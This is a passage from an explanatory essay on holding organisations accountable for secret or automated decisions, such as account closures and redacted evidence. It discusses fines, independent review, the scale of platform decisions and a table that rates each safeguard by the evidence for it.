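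Fines are harder to set at the right level. Suppose hiding a document is worth €1 million to a company, and only one refusal in 50 reaches a judge. The expected penalty then exceeds the benefit only if the fine is above €50 million. Uber's daily penalties in the drivers' case came to far less. Companies also fight larger fines for longer. PPC Land cites an analysis from May 2026 which found that courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators had announced.

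A heavy penalty for secrecy can also produce the wrong result. If a bank loses its case whenever it stays silent, a launderer might win because the bank cannot explain itself without breaking the ban on disclosing suspicious activity reports. The penalty should therefore apply only if an independent reviewer has rejected the reason for secrecy, or if the organisation has refused to show a reviewer its material.

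### Can this work for millions of decisions?

The Oregon case concerned thirteen people, while a large platform may restrict more accounts than that every minute, too many for any court to examine each one. But the safeguards do not all have to apply to every decision, and those that take the most work are needed least often.

The hypothetical platform that flags 594,500 accounts can automatically send each user the rule, the date and the main reason. If a person spent 15 minutes on each account before closing it, the reviews would take about 149,000 hours, or the work of some 93 full-time employees. That expense is real but manageable for a business with 100 million accounts. If one flagged user in ten then complained, and one complaint in a hundred led to a dispute about secret material, independent reviewers would have to examine about 595 files. By comparison, Appeals Centre Europe issued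 more than 10,000 decisions in a year.

In urgent cases, staff could still freeze an account first and review it within days. Small forums would need lighter rules, as they already have under the Digital Services Act. Organisations should spend more than 15 minutes on a complicated fraud case if they need to, since an employee who lacks time to understand a case cannot meaningfully approve the closure.

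The table rates the safeguards by the evidence described so far. "Strong" means the safeguard changed outcomes in real cases. "Moderate" means it exposed mistakes or improved a procedure but often did not overturn the decision. "Limited" means the support comes mainly from reasoning or from a single case.

| Safeguard | Best evidence | How it fails | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of harm for each item | X had to disclose five of seven kinds of redacted material | The same vague harm for every item; nobody asks for proof | Strong |
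| Closed review by someone independent | Dutch judges rejected most of X's redactions; in Reynolds nobody read the report, and the claim survived for decades | The reviewer cannot hear the person's side; the reviewed organisation sets the terms | Strong for testing secrecy, weak for testing accusations |
| Essence of the grounds | ZZ could partly answer the allegations he knew; after *Latif*, seven of thirteen people learned that they were not on the list | The summary shrinks to a label | Moderate to strong |
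| Marked redactions, reasons and a preserved original | METR could confirm that Anthropic had marked every gap; the Reynolds report survived to be checked | The author leaves the fact out instead of redacting it | Moderate |
| Human with power to reverse | Staff rejected at least five out of six automated passenger matches | Quotas, fear of punishment, software that nobody can follow | Strong where the review is real |
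| Published error and appeal rates | British benefit figures and EU passenger figures revealed high error rates | Averages, self-selected appeals, no consequence | Moderate |
| Expiry dates | The Reynolds report became public without a lawsuit | Long periods and routine renewal | Limited |
| Cost for overclaiming | Bunq lost two disputes over account closures that it would not explain | Fines too small, or evidence that the organisation is happy to lose | Moderate |
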